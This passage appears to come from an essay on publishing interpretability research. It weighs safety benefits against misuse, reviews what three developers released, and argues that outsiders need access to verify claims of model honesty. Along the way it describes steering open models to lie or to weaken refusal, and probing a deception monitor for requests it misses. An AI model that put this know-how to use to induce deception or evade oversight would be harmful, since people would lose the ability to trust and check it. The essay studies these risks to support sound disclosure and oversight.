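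More control over models is also good only if the people who have it use it well. Keeping the maps secret wouldn't protect the public from a government that used them for censorship, because the government would still have them and outsiders would find it harder to notice the censorship.

### Criteria for publishing

Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan later considered whether researchers should publish research on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal mechanisms. According to Mckernon's summary, they advise that it may be best to share some results only with selected people and groups.

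The main criterion is how much a result helps safety relative to capabilities. A basic insight into how networks compute calls for the most caution, because developers might use it to redesign their models. Methods of detection, such as probes, seem less risky, and finding one more circuit in a familiar model carries very little risk. Publication can't be undone, so researchers who are unsure can widen the audience gradually, from a private document for trusted colleagues to a specialist forum, a public preprint and then a conference. A few results will probably do most of the good and most of the harm, so a series of harmless papers is poor evidence that the next important one will be harmless.

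For misuse, this ranking is almost reversed. A new theory of superposition would be useless to a scammer. The refusal direction was a narrow finding about existing models, which would rank as fairly low risk for capabilities, but it is the clearest case so far of an interpretability result that people have misused.

Biologists have criteria that fit misuse better. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, by Lewis, Millett and colleagues, recommends considering possible harms before research begins, estimating how much the information would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

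Suppose a team finds a direction that makes an open-weight model lie when added to its activations, and trains a probe that catches most of those lies. The team might publish the probe and its error rates but give the direction only to researchers who want to test it. Publishing the probe would still carry some risk, because a linear probe's weights are also a direction that somebody could try adding. However, the directions best for detecting a concept are often not the best for steering, so the probe may be less useful for making the model lie than one would expect.

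Secrecy also harms the research itself. Researchers check their work more carefully when they expect to publish it, and publication lets others find their mistakes. Newcomers can't build on documents that circulate only among friends. If a result looks too dangerous to publish, it is often better to work on something else.

### What three developers have released

Anthropic set out its general publication policy in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable, to avoid speeding up AI progress, but it classes interpretability separately, as "alignment science". Sorting projects by purpose is simple, but it can miss how other people will use the results. For example, Anthropic's own research on induction heads would count as alignment science, yet it helped to inspire new model designs.

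In the 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size, left the units off some graphs and used a simplified tokenizer, for what they called "safety and competitive reasons". They left out the example texts for some features because the content was offensive, but published examples for features related to biological weapons, deception and scams. Outsiders can read these examples and judge whether the labels fit, but without access to the model's activations they can't repeat the steering experiments or misuse the features directly. The missing details probably protect Anthropic from competitors more than they prevent fraud, since knowing the model's size wouldn't help a fraudster who can't alter the model.

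Goodfire faced a harder choice because its models were already open-weight. It removed about 30% of the features from its dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% from the one for Llama 3.3 70B. Goodfire notes that these figures include dead features, so they aren't counts of the features it considered harmful. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the chat data used in training. The company also removed "toxic features" from the 70B dictionary it offers for download.

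Anyone can download that dictionary and test the remaining features, but they can't check whether Goodfire removed the right ones. Goodfire says it carefully considers safety researchers' requests for the missing features, but it doesn't give its criteria. The removals also offer limited protection. Goodfire trained the 70B dictionary on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million chatbot conversations that other researchers can get, so somebody with enough computing power could train a similar dictionary and keep all the features. Goodfire didn't think releasing dictionaries for the leading open models of the time would meaningfully change the risks.

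In February 2026, Goodfire retired its demonstration and the service that let customers steer models. A company can't withdraw a dictionary in the same way once people have saved it on their own computers.

Google DeepMind has released the most. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of its open-weight Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The company stored about 110 petabytes of data to make them, which few outsiders could afford. Some of the tools are for studying jailbreaks and refusal in the models' chat versions. The announcement shows a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails and doesn't mention removing any features.

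Outsiders who have both the models and the dictionaries can repeat almost any experiment and change whatever they like. Several of the studies showing that features often don't do what their labels suggest used Gemma models. A fraudster could search the same dictionaries for features that weaken refusal, although simpler methods already work well. But people can't use a map of Gemma to check whether Gemini, Google's closed commercial model, is honest.

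Anthropic did something similar with its natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to audit closed Claude models, but released the training code and finished autoencoders only for open-weight models. Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for interpretability tools, lets people run these autoencoders and submit their own. The release has already let Lek and colleagues measure how much invented detail the autoencoders' descriptions contain and try out a remedy.

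Because edited descriptions can steer a model, someone could try to make it more deceptive by rewriting a sentence about its intentions. But even changing a rhyme this way worked only about half the time, so for now prompting the model to deceive would be easier. Reading the descriptions to learn what the model has inferred about a user might be a more practical misuse.

### Four ways to share a map

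These releases fall between full publication and complete secrecy. The table compares four options for a developer that has found deception features in its model.

| Option | What outsiders can check | What a misuser gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | All the results, if the weights are also public | Ready-made directions | Nobody can take it back |
| Publish methods without the harmful directions | Whether the method works on other features | Instructions for finding the directions | The most important results are the hardest to check |
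| Give access to vetted researchers | Whatever the access covers | Little, unless someone leaks it | The developer chooses the researchers |
| Keep everything inside | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone steals it | Everyone has to trust the developer |

Withholding an open-weight model's harmful directions makes sense mainly when they would be hard to find. A researcher can find the direction for a well-known trait in an afternoon with a few labelled examples, so withholding it mostly inconveniences honest researchers. A list of hundreds of tested features that weaken safeguards would save an attacker much more work, so there is a better case for sharing it only with people who can help fix the weaknesses.

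The developer of a closed model could publish the whole dictionary without helping misusers much, but outsiders couldn't use it to verify the developer's claims without access to the model's activations. This makes vetted access the most useful option, even though it is more trouble than posting a paper. The developer could let researchers submit their own prompts and send them the readings, without handing over the weights. It would have to limit who could do this and how often, because a misuser with unlimited attempts could search for requests that the deception monitor misses.

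Mckernon compares restricted sharing to the samples of smallpox virus that a few secure laboratories still keep for research, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Knowledge is harder to contain than a virus because someone can rediscover a direction from a description of the method, or remember it after changing jobs. A network of trusted researchers across several organisations probably couldn't contain a sensitive result indefinitely, but it might do so for a year or two, which could be long enough for developers to repair a safeguard.

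### Taking a developer's word for it

Keeping the map secret prevents its misuse, but it also prevents anyone else from checking a developer's claim that its model is honest. That claim may rest on a deception probe that flagged nothing during testing. The result depends on which lies the developer tested, who labelled them and where it set the threshold, and a mistake in any of these can make the model look more honest than it is.

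Apollo Research's deception probe had a mistake in its threshold that inflated its catch rate. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute could find the mistake because Apollo had released its code and used an open-weight model. If a company had made the same mistake with a private probe on a closed model, its customers would have gone on believing the inflated rate.

No one has publicly checked the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a comparable way. Anthropic described the audit's 14 directions, and how misbehaviour changed when it suppressed them, in much more detail than it had to, but readers still can't rerun the tests or try other directions. Nanda repeated part of the later J-space research on an open-weight model, which usefully tested the method but couldn't confirm what Anthropic had found inside Claude.

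Outside researchers would also need evidence that the model they examined is the one customers use. A company could pass an honest audit and add a steering vector afterward, and customers would see only the text. The public found out about Anthropic's plan to quietly weaken some of Claude Fable 5's answers because the company had announced it.
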